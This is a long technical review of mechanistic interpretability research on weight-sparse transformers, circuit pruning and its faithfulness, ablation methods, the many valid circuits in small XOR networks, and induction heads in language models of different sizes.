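Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each one, they looked for the smallest subnetwork of nodes and edges that could do the task. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

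Every node has an adjustable number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activity stays fixed at its average over the training text, which is mean ablation. The search adjusts all these numbers to minimise

task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, and λ sets the penalty for each node kept. An on/off switch has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. At the end, the program keeps the fewest nodes that reach a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

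For each combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times with different settings. They also fitted a scale and a shift for each pruned model's final scores, and say it is unclear whether this is principled.

### How a sparse model closes a string

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In this task, the string opens with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')` to close it.

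The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons read the opening token. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Several layers later, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value:

| Opening token | Key (is it a quote?) | Value (which type?) | What the head adds at the last token |
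|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive | support for `")` |
| `('` | positive | negative | support for `')` |

The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head always attends to the token with a high key, which is the opening quote. It skips the text of the string and copies the quote's type to the last token.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these connections as sufficient, because the circuit works without the rest of the model, and necessary, because the model fails without the circuit. The neurons and attention channels have 41 edges, and the circuit uses nine of them. With so few edges, someone might have been able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

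Treating the head's query as constant is still a simplification. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query for all training text, not only for strings, the loss rose by 0.000026. Removing the head's output altogether raised it by 0.000147, so the simplification misses about a sixth of what the head contributes on ordinary code.

### A circuit that predicts mistakes

A second task is to close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is inside another list. To count open brackets, one attention head attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that is on at each open bracket. A later head makes `]]` more likely if the average is above a threshold.

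But an average also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one open bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model is likely to write `]` by mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list is likely to cause the opposite mistake.

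Both mistakes occurred in the full, unpruned model, and the problem with long lists even occurred in ordinary dense models of similar ability. This test is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because nobody had fitted the mask to these prompts. The explanation of the 432-parameter network has not yet passed a test of this kind.

However, this account is less complete than the one for strings. The simplified circuit involves only six channels, but 283 edges connect them to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other parts that have another 1,217 edges. They also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They chose the three circuits they examined closely because those circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each.

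### Smaller circuits in larger models

On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Making a model of a given size sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions.

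So in this case, starting with a larger network gives a smaller circuit. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has fewer connections per unit and more possible places for each connection. The modular addition networks also became easier to describe as they got wider.

Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training on more text generally made the circuits larger. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Better software could narrow some of this gap, but graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of that. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

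### Bridges to dense models

Even if sparse models take too much compute to replace dense ones, they could still help explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's internal vector into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back. Training penalises bad translations. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

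To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the quote type to the value it would have for a single quote. They then used the bridges to translate this change and added the result to the dense model's internal vectors. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment made a dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, as if the line had been `while True`, but the effect was weaker.

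The experiment shows that the dense model represents the type of quote in a direction that affects its answer. It doesn't show that the dense model finds the type with one neuron and copies it with one head, since it could get the same information in many other ways. The sparse model was also trained to imitate this dense model, so their agreement is weak evidence about sparse models trained without imitating a dense model.

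Gao and colleagues report that separately trained sparse and dense models tend to have high loss on the same tokens. Their losses correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained with different random seeds. This is agreement in outputs, the weakest of the three senses of "the same mechanism".

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for parts that dense and weight-sparse transformers share. They trained both kinds to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was low when they compared groups of connections, sometimes close to what random selection would give. It was much higher when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule for breaking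 ties tended to pick the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply. So far there is little evidence that dense and sparse models use the same parts, although two models could follow the same algorithm with different heads.

### The replication

In early 2026 Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on a smaller scale as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The models had two layers and learned from simple children's stories. Drori used three tasks:

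| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | when leo ran to the beach, … | he |
| Indirect objects, simplified | when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him |
| Question marks | why do you want that key … | ? |

The main result held up on the first two tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked readable as well. (The models differed in their number of nonzero weights, so the comparison of sizes is rough.)

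Drori then checked whether the circuits reflected what the full models do. They might not, because a mask alone can make an untrained image classifier work.

The first check was a nonsense task in which the correct answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Neither word is a sensible way to continue the story. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it used about 30 nodes, while the ordinary pronoun task needed about 10.

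The nonsense circuit probably includes a mechanism that the model really uses. The model has to distinguish male from female names to choose between "he" and "she", so the search could reuse that mechanism and only needed to find nodes that happen to push towards "is" and "when". If so, about 20 additional nodes are enough to connect a real mechanism to an arbitrary answer. The same thing could happen on a real task without anyone noticing, because the answers would look right.

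### Parts that change their function

Drori also compared individual nodes before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name. The pronoun circuit includes this head but none of its queries or keys, so in the circuit the head attends to all words equally. The circuit still works because the search kept only value channels that respond to names and hardly to anything else. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would conclude that the model averages over the sentence, when the full model attends specifically to the name.

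Some nodes seemed to change meaning between the pruned model and the full one. One node in an indirect object circuit was negative for female names and near zero for male names in the pruned model, but positive for male names and near zero for female names in the full model. This change may be less serious than it looks, because the node is higher for male names in both models and only the baseline has moved. Two other changes are harder to explain. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. Another node's activity at the end of the sentence indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but didn't depend on the first name in the full one.

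The last check used new prompts. In the pruning data for the indirect object task, the two names always had opposite genders, so a model could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, as in "when rita was at the house, mia hugged …". One full model got 89% right with opposite genders and 81% with the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name.

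Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starts and orders of the data. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs. Many of these circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule.

Some of the blame lies with the pruning data, which gave the search no reason to prefer one rule over the other. Adding same-gender prompts would probably get rid of the wrong circuits. But researchers want circuits to tell them which rule a model follows, and they can only add the right prompts if they already suspect the wrong rule. The runs also show how little one small circuit proves, since the same search on the same model gave circuits with opposite behaviour. (Networks for XOR, the function that is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, show the same problem in a much simpler setting.)

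### Why normalization helps a small circuit

Transformers normalize their internal vectors to roughly the same size before each layer and before computing the final scores. Drori found that this gives small circuits an unfair advantage.

Suppose 100 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole vector has size 20. Normalization divides by the size, which leaves 0.5 in the right direction. If pruning keeps only three of those nodes, they add 0.3, but most other contributions are gone too, so the size of the vector might be only 0.5. Normalization then leaves 0.6 in the right direction, and the three nodes appear to contribute at least as much as all 100 did.

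Freezing the normalization fixes this. For each batch of text, one runs the full model, saves the numbers it divides by, and reuses them in the pruned model. In the example, the three nodes would then contribute only 0.3/20 = 0.015. When Drori did this, the circuits became much larger.

However, freezing normalization did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved results for the model of width 3,072 and worsened them for the model of width 1,024. Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and used them for all 100 runs, so one model may have had unlucky settings. Freezing normalization would also do little about the scale that Gao and colleagues fitted to the final scores, which can amplify a weak signal in much the same way.

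### Effects that cancel

Removing many parts at once can also mislead a search, because the removed parts may cancel each other out. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and two parts outside it, P and Q, add 3 and −3. Removing both leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter. But removing only P would lower the score to −2 and change the answer.

A search can also use this to create behaviour. If it keeps P and removes Q, the score rises to 4, although nothing in the full model gives the answer that much support. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the search can combine many such effects to get almost any result.

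Gao and colleagues considered the objection that mean ablation puts a model into unnatural states. They replied that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of parts chosen at random, but the search tries a very large number of combinations and keeps those that help. Their check that the model fails without the circuit doesn't rule out that the unnatural states improve the circuit's performance, because P matters to the full model too.

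Zero ablation may have made the problem worse in the replication. Drori chose it because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Another researcher replied that they generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation. So Drori's results don't apply directly to the circuits for strings and brackets, which tests on the full models also support.

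### Random and adversarial ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines parts as unimportant if removing all of them, some of them, or a fraction of each leaves the output the same. With ten parts outside the circuit, there are 1,024 ways to keep or remove them, and ordinary pruning tests only the one that removes all ten. Random ablation tests many combinations by removing a random amount of each part. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination.

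Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared the three approaches at the company Goodfire. They had split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into about 10,000 simple components, and looked for the ones that make it predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown":

| How the search treats the other components | Components it keeps |
|---|---|
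| Removes all of them | 6 |
| Removes a random amount of each | 14 |
| Removes the most damaging combination | about 150 |

The six-component circuit predicted "her" after "The lady lost" with a probability of 0.895. But under adversarial ablation, the probability of "her" after "The princess lost" fell below 0.0005 for both the six-component and the 14-component circuit. The six components are enough to support "her", but they don't suppress the other parts of the model that support different words.

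Simple removal was also misleading in a case where the model has to close an angle bracket in `< u , v >`. The full model gives the right token a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention components in its second layer lowered this to 0.015, so they are clearly important. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same components from the circuit, with everything else already gone, the probability stayed at almost 1. That test alone would suggest that the components do nothing. In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that such results cast some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods.

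In adversarial ablation, an adversary that can choose a different combination of ablations for each input may break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Goodfire's adversary therefore has to use one combination for a whole batch. The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues used a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities to see how far the ablations moved the predictions of their whole decomposed model. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. They reasonably argue that nobody should demand complete robustness, but that doesn't settle how many steps the search should run. The searches for the princess circuit used only four.

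The larger circuits are also much harder to read. Bushnaq and colleagues traced a few paths through the 150 components and did not try to explain the rest. This is a serious drawback for a method whose appeal was that the circuits were small enough to understand.

### Does sparse training still help?

Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning method and have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. A sparse model could have simple mechanisms even if pruning fails to find them. Drori proposes developing a more faithful pruning method and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The 16-fold difference could shrink or grow, depending on whether the current method is less faithful for sparse models or for dense ones.

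Some evidence doesn't depend on the search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time to find when each one matters, across all the text a model is meant to handle. They gave a language model the places where removing a weight changed the predictions most, and it wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when that weight matters, each as a short Python function. For one weight, the best rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

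To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applies. A good rule undoes at least 75% of the damage. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must undo at most 25%, and the rule may not apply to more than half of all tokens. They tested each rule on new text, and then more strictly on ten further samples:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a good rule on new text | Under the stricter test |
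|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they learned from the same text. Under the stricter test, the sparse one did about six times as well. Removing a single weight can't produce the elaborate cancellations that a mask can, so this result is good evidence that sparse training itself makes weights easier to describe.

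Some of the difference may arise because removing a weight from a sparse model tends to do more damage, as fewer other weights contribute to the same computation, and larger effects make a pattern easier to find. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects. The absolute percentages are less certain, because they varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules.

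Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no rule that passes the stricter test. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most depend on only one or two neighbouring tokens, so they can't express a condition like "inside an open string", which the string circuit has to track.

### Connections that only add noise

Sparse models may be easier to describe partly because they lack a certain kind of useless connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies such connections in a dense one-layer transformer.

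The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are 4,096², or about 16.8 million, pairs of a current token and a possible next token. Multiplying the model's matrices together gives a single number for each pair, called a virtual weight, that measures how strongly the first token directly supports the second. All 16.8 million virtual weights depend on about 2.1 million actual parameters, because everything passes through internal vectors of length 256. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and improving one changes many others.

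Some virtual weights are therefore accidents. When the model spells out ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to follow "IN" with "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This does little harm because other paths through the model outweigh it. Turner and colleagues call such irrelevant or harmful connections interference weights. They would mislead someone who tried to understand the model by reading its largest connections.

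They then extended the calculation to the attention heads and the feed-forward layer, which gave 331 million virtual weights, and estimated how much each one affects the model's predictions. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing the weights to remove by size rather than estimated effect gave much worse results.

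This fits the suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that dense networks approximate larger, sparser ones. On that view, interference weights are errors in the approximation, and a weight-sparse model shows what the computation would look like without them. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a later post by one of the researchers behind the sparse models, says the big advantage of these models is that they are certain to have no interference weights, and the "terrible cost" is the expense of training them.

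But the dense model did not reduce to a small sparse network. The remaining 30% is about 99 million virtual weights, roughly 34 times as many as the original model has parameters. With only 1% left, about as many as the original has parameters, the model predicted much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped on average, most of them very slightly. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look sparser if they described it using better-chosen features, such as parts of speech instead of single tokens, but nobody has found such a description yet.

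## A network for XOR: how many small circuits explain it

Drori's repeated searches of one language model produced circuits with opposite behaviour. Nobody knows how many more circuits that model contains, because it has far too many subnetworks to test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every subnetwork of networks small enough to make this possible. These networks compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

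XOR is about the simplest function with a mechanism worth explaining. A single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can compute AND or OR but not XOR, so a network has to combine intermediate results, and we can ask which ones it uses. The main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three units, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep or remove them.

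### Counting every explanation

In this study, an explanation consists of a circuit and an interpretation. The circuit is any part of the network that contains a path from the inputs to the output. The interpretation assigns each unit in the circuit a logic gate and a cutoff, and the unit's activity counts as 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. An interpretation is consistent if each unit's gate, applied to the 0s and 1s of the units that feed it, always gives that unit's own 0 or 1.

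Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right output for every test input. They then worked through each perfect circuit layer by layer and listed all consistent choices of cutoffs and gates.

The search found 85 perfect circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Only about one in 3,000 ways of choosing connections passed the test for a perfect circuit, so the test was not especially lenient.

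Searching in the opposite direction didn't give a unique answer either. This search started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for units that could hold its intermediate results. Each match was tested by replacing a unit's activity with its activity on another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas tried matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

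The number of explanations rose steeply with network width. In networks with two units per hidden layer, the median was 38 for the search that starts with circuits and 8 for the one that starts with formulas. With five units per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700, partly because the wider network has 40 connections to choose from instead of 10. These counts are too low, since Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit.

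Training made less difference than one might hope:

- Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.
- Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.
- Training to a lower error had little effect, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

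Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last layers, which have three inputs, two layers of three units, and one output. These layers had 3,209 valid circuits. Each one, combined with all the earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But telling 0 from 1 is easy, and the earlier layers may already have mostly separated the two digits. If so, the last layers only have to pass on an answer, which many different paths could do.

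### Twenty-four descriptions of the same activity

These numbers exaggerate how many different mechanisms there are. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, with their cutoffs. From the cutoffs one can work out how active each unit is when neither input is on, when one is, and when both are:

| Unit | Least active | In between | Most active |
|---|---|---|---|
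| First layer, unit 1 | both on | one on | neither on |
| First layer, unit 2 | both on | one on | neither on |
| Second layer, unit 1 | one on | neither on | both on |
| Second layer, unit 2 | both on | neither on | one on |

Every unit has three levels of activity, but a logic gate has only two values, so each interpretation has to treat two of the levels as the same value. The first unit is a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are on) if the cutoff is low, and a NOR gate (1 only if both are off) if it is high.

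Some interpretations also differ only in cases that never occur. For example, one interpretation assigns the output unit the gate "not X" and another assigns it "Y and not X", where X and Y are the two second-layer units. These gates disagree only when X and Y are both 0, which never happens under either interpretation. Treating such gates as the same reduces the 24 interpretations to six. All six are ways of rounding the table above, so a single description that allowed three levels would be enough.

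Something similar probably explains many of the circuits. Seven connections that don't affect the answers would alone turn one circuit into 2⁷ = 128, since each can be kept or removed.

### Two circuits in one network

Not all of the variety is of this kind, though. Consider a network with inputs a and b and four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

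Its score is h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄, and it answers "true" if the score is above 0.5.

| a | b | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair of units counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. The second pair measures how far apart the inputs are. Each pair computes XOR by itself, but the methods are different. If both inputs are 0.5, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0.

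Of the 16 ways to keep or remove the units, six give a perfect circuit. No single unit is enough, so the two pairs tie for the smallest. Counting parameters instead of units would break the tie in favour of the second pair, because the first needs an extra number, the −1 in h₂. But that only makes the second pair shorter to write down. The full network uses both pairs, so which circuit is smallest depends on what we choose to count and doesn't show which method the network uses.

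Most searches also find circuits that are minimal only in a weaker sense than "smallest". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. Its example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. One part copies x₂, two copy x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and one is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR, and everything cancels except x₂.

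| Kind of minimal circuit | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All parts except the one that is always 0 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | The copy of x₂ and both copies of x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | One copy of x₁ and one x₁ XOR x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | The copy of x₂ |

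A search that removes one part at a time can stop at a locally minimal circuit, as in the second row, even though the circuit would still work with both copies of x₁ removed. Of the 64 possible subsets in this example, 16 work, five are subset-minimal, and only one has the smallest size. That smallest circuit includes none of the four parts that carry x₁ or x₁ XOR x₂, yet removing any one of them from the full network changes its answers.

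### Does having many circuits mean there is no single mechanism?

Large language models also have many circuits for one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for indirect object circuits and penalised each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both always preferred the right name. They shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections were in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that having many is a normal feature of the model, unlike backup heads that take over after damage.

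Their smallest circuit gives a reason for doubt. Its three connections lead from the input to the first feed-forward layer, from there to the values of one attention head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), and from that head to the output. The circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, this head is a negative name mover, which attends mostly to Mary and lowers Mary's score. But in the three-connection circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend to all words equally. Because John occurs twice and Mary once, the head would lower John's score about twice as much, leaving Mary with the higher score.

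If this is right, the circuit works by using the head in a way the full model doesn't. Some of the many circuits would then be artifacts of the test, which replaces removed signals with zeros and checks only which of two names scores higher.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives more direct evidence that different circuits can share a mechanism. In its main task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, then must produce the target word. The experimenters ran separate circuit searches for words of different frequencies and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

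In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared 37% of their combined connections on average, hardly less than the 39% shared by circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. To test whether the differences mattered, the experimenters added the connections found for only one frequency range to those found for all ranges. These connections looked specialised, but adding them raised accuracy almost as much on other words (73 percentage points) as on words in that range (76 points).

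The experimenters also checked that their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablations had already shown that six of these transformers used different parts for the two rules. The circuits found for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

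This is good evidence about copying, but a shared mechanism was likely from the start, because copying a rare word is the same task as copying a common one. The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and reports that its circuits were not interchangeable in function.

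### One task, several mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked at the opposite possibility, that one circuit contains several mechanisms. They first mixed examples from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A search on the mixed examples returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its connections were also in the circuits for the two separate tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

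They then made variants of single tasks by changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of words. For each of 136 pairs of variants, they tested whether the circuit for one also worked on the other:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that language models often use different mechanisms within a task. The seven pairs in the last row are the strongest support for this claim. The 86 pairs are ambiguous, because one circuit may contain all of the other plus a few extra parts for a harder variant. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that object and 0.27 on the eighth. The model might need a different method for later objects, or the same method with more connections.

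They also tried to find the different mechanisms automatically by grouping examples in which similar connections mattered. This mostly separated the variants in the seven clear cases. In the other cases, the circuits for these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits for random groups.

The two studies are compatible, because changing how common a word is doesn't change the task, whereas adding a third person to a sentence might. Their results differ more on whether shared connections indicate a shared function. Rai and colleagues found that the two tend to go together. The median overlap was 45% in the seven clear failures, compared with 54% in the pairs where both circuits worked, and in Qwen2.5-7B both overlap and transfer fell as positions in the list got further apart. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with an overlap of 37% mostly worked on each other's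 examples. The comparison is rough because the methods and models differ, but low overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits work differently.

### Stricter tests

The easiest way to reduce the number of circuits is to require them to do more than produce the right answer. When Chen and colleagues searched for indirect object circuits that matched GPT-2's probabilities for all words, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. When the same search only required circuits to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. The circuits found under the stricter requirement were larger, with about 499 connections on average instead of 320.

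One can also require a circuit to agree with the network over a continuous range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues checked this with software that proves bounds on a network's output. For a network that reads digits, ordinary searches found circuits of about 13 units, and only 19% of these stayed close to the full network throughout a small range around the test images. A search that included the proof found circuits of about 16 units, and all of them stayed close throughout that range, but it took ten minutes instead of a third of a second. The same approach can cover a range of replacement values for the removed parts. If the requirements on inputs and replacements fit together in the right way, adding parts can never break a circuit, and a simple search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit, though there may be several.

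Another option is to require the circuit to be stable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in different examples of the same concept can change a circuit substantially. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. Choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness score is less safe. Geng and colleagues found that in one group of cases where the worse circuit had the higher score, choosing it lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

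Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. That could reduce the number of qualifying circuits to one, but perhaps only by keeping the whole network. In the four-unit XOR network, a circuit has to include all four units if it must reproduce the score of 2 and not just the answer "true".

An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Sun and Toneva point out that interpretations can't be unique anyway, because each depends on a chosen level of detail, and a circuit is always a trivial interpretation of itself. Méloux and colleagues compare having several explanations to having both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

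The comparison works only if the explanations make the same predictions, but the two XOR circuits lead to different ones. If the network used only h₁ and h₂, it would fail without h₁, but it still gets all four cases right. If it used only h₃ and h₄, it would still work without h₂, but removing h₂ makes it answer "true" when both inputs are on.

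## Language models of different sizes: do circuits carry over

For language models, working out a mechanism in a very small model and then looking for it in larger ones is more practical than testing every subnetwork. The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B came after token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token.

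### Why an induction head needs two layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. With only one attention layer, such heads did not develop, and a short example shows why. Take the tokens

red box tin cup red

If a text starts with "red box" and ends with a second "red", the next token should be "box". To predict it, a head at the second "red" has to attend to "box" because it came right after the first "red". In a one-layer transformer, the key at "box" depends only on that token and its position. That key would be the same if the text had started with "green box", so no query can select "box" based on the token before it.

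A head in a one-layer transformer can learn only fixed rules from the training text, for example that "box" is more likely after "red" if "box" has already occurred. Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams. In their one-layer transformer, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens in this way. This is a crude use of context, and it doesn't help with two tokens that never appear together in the training text.

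With two layers, a head in the first layer can attend to the previous token at every position and add a copy of it to the residual stream. A head in the second layer then uses these copies as its keys:

| Token | Copy of the previous token | Does it match the query, "red"? |
|---|---|---|
| red | none | no |
| box | red | yes |
| tin | box | no |
| cup | tin | no |
| red | cup | no |

The second head attends to "box" and copies it to the output. This is key composition, which also occurs in the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. (Models that keep position codes in the residual stream can also use a different method, and some induction heads match more than one earlier token.)

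Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such text, but the heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also checked the weights. If the account is right, one matrix should give high scores to matching tokens, and another should raise the score of whatever token the head attends to. In every induction head, both matrices had almost entirely positive eigenvalues, which is good evidence of matching and copying, but not proof.

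### The same heads in larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in large models. Feed-forward layers make the weights of these models much harder to analyse, so the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour, as heads that continue repeated sequences. It then argued that these heads play a major role in a model's general ability to pick up a pattern or a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

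One piece of evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is that the two appear at about the same time during training. This is suggestive, but another part of the model could form at about that time and be responsible for most of the in-context learning.

*Function vectors* are a good candidate for such a part. They are internal vectors that encode a task, such as turning a singular noun into a plural. A prompt might contain the examples "cat: cats" and "dog: dogs", followed by "house:". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the heads that matter most for such prompts in the language model GPT-J. These heads attended most strongly to the answers in the examples, "cats" and "dogs", much as an induction head would. But several didn't show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens, so they were probably doing something else.

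Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with heads that encode the task. The models they studied included seven from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two kinds of head are distinct but correlated. The paper found that the heads that encode the task matter more for learning from examples, especially in larger models.

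A mechanism can carry over to larger models and still become less important there. The analysis of the two-layer transformer correctly described a mechanism that larger models also have, but this mechanism accounts for little of how larger models learn from examples, and for less as the models grow.

### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one's

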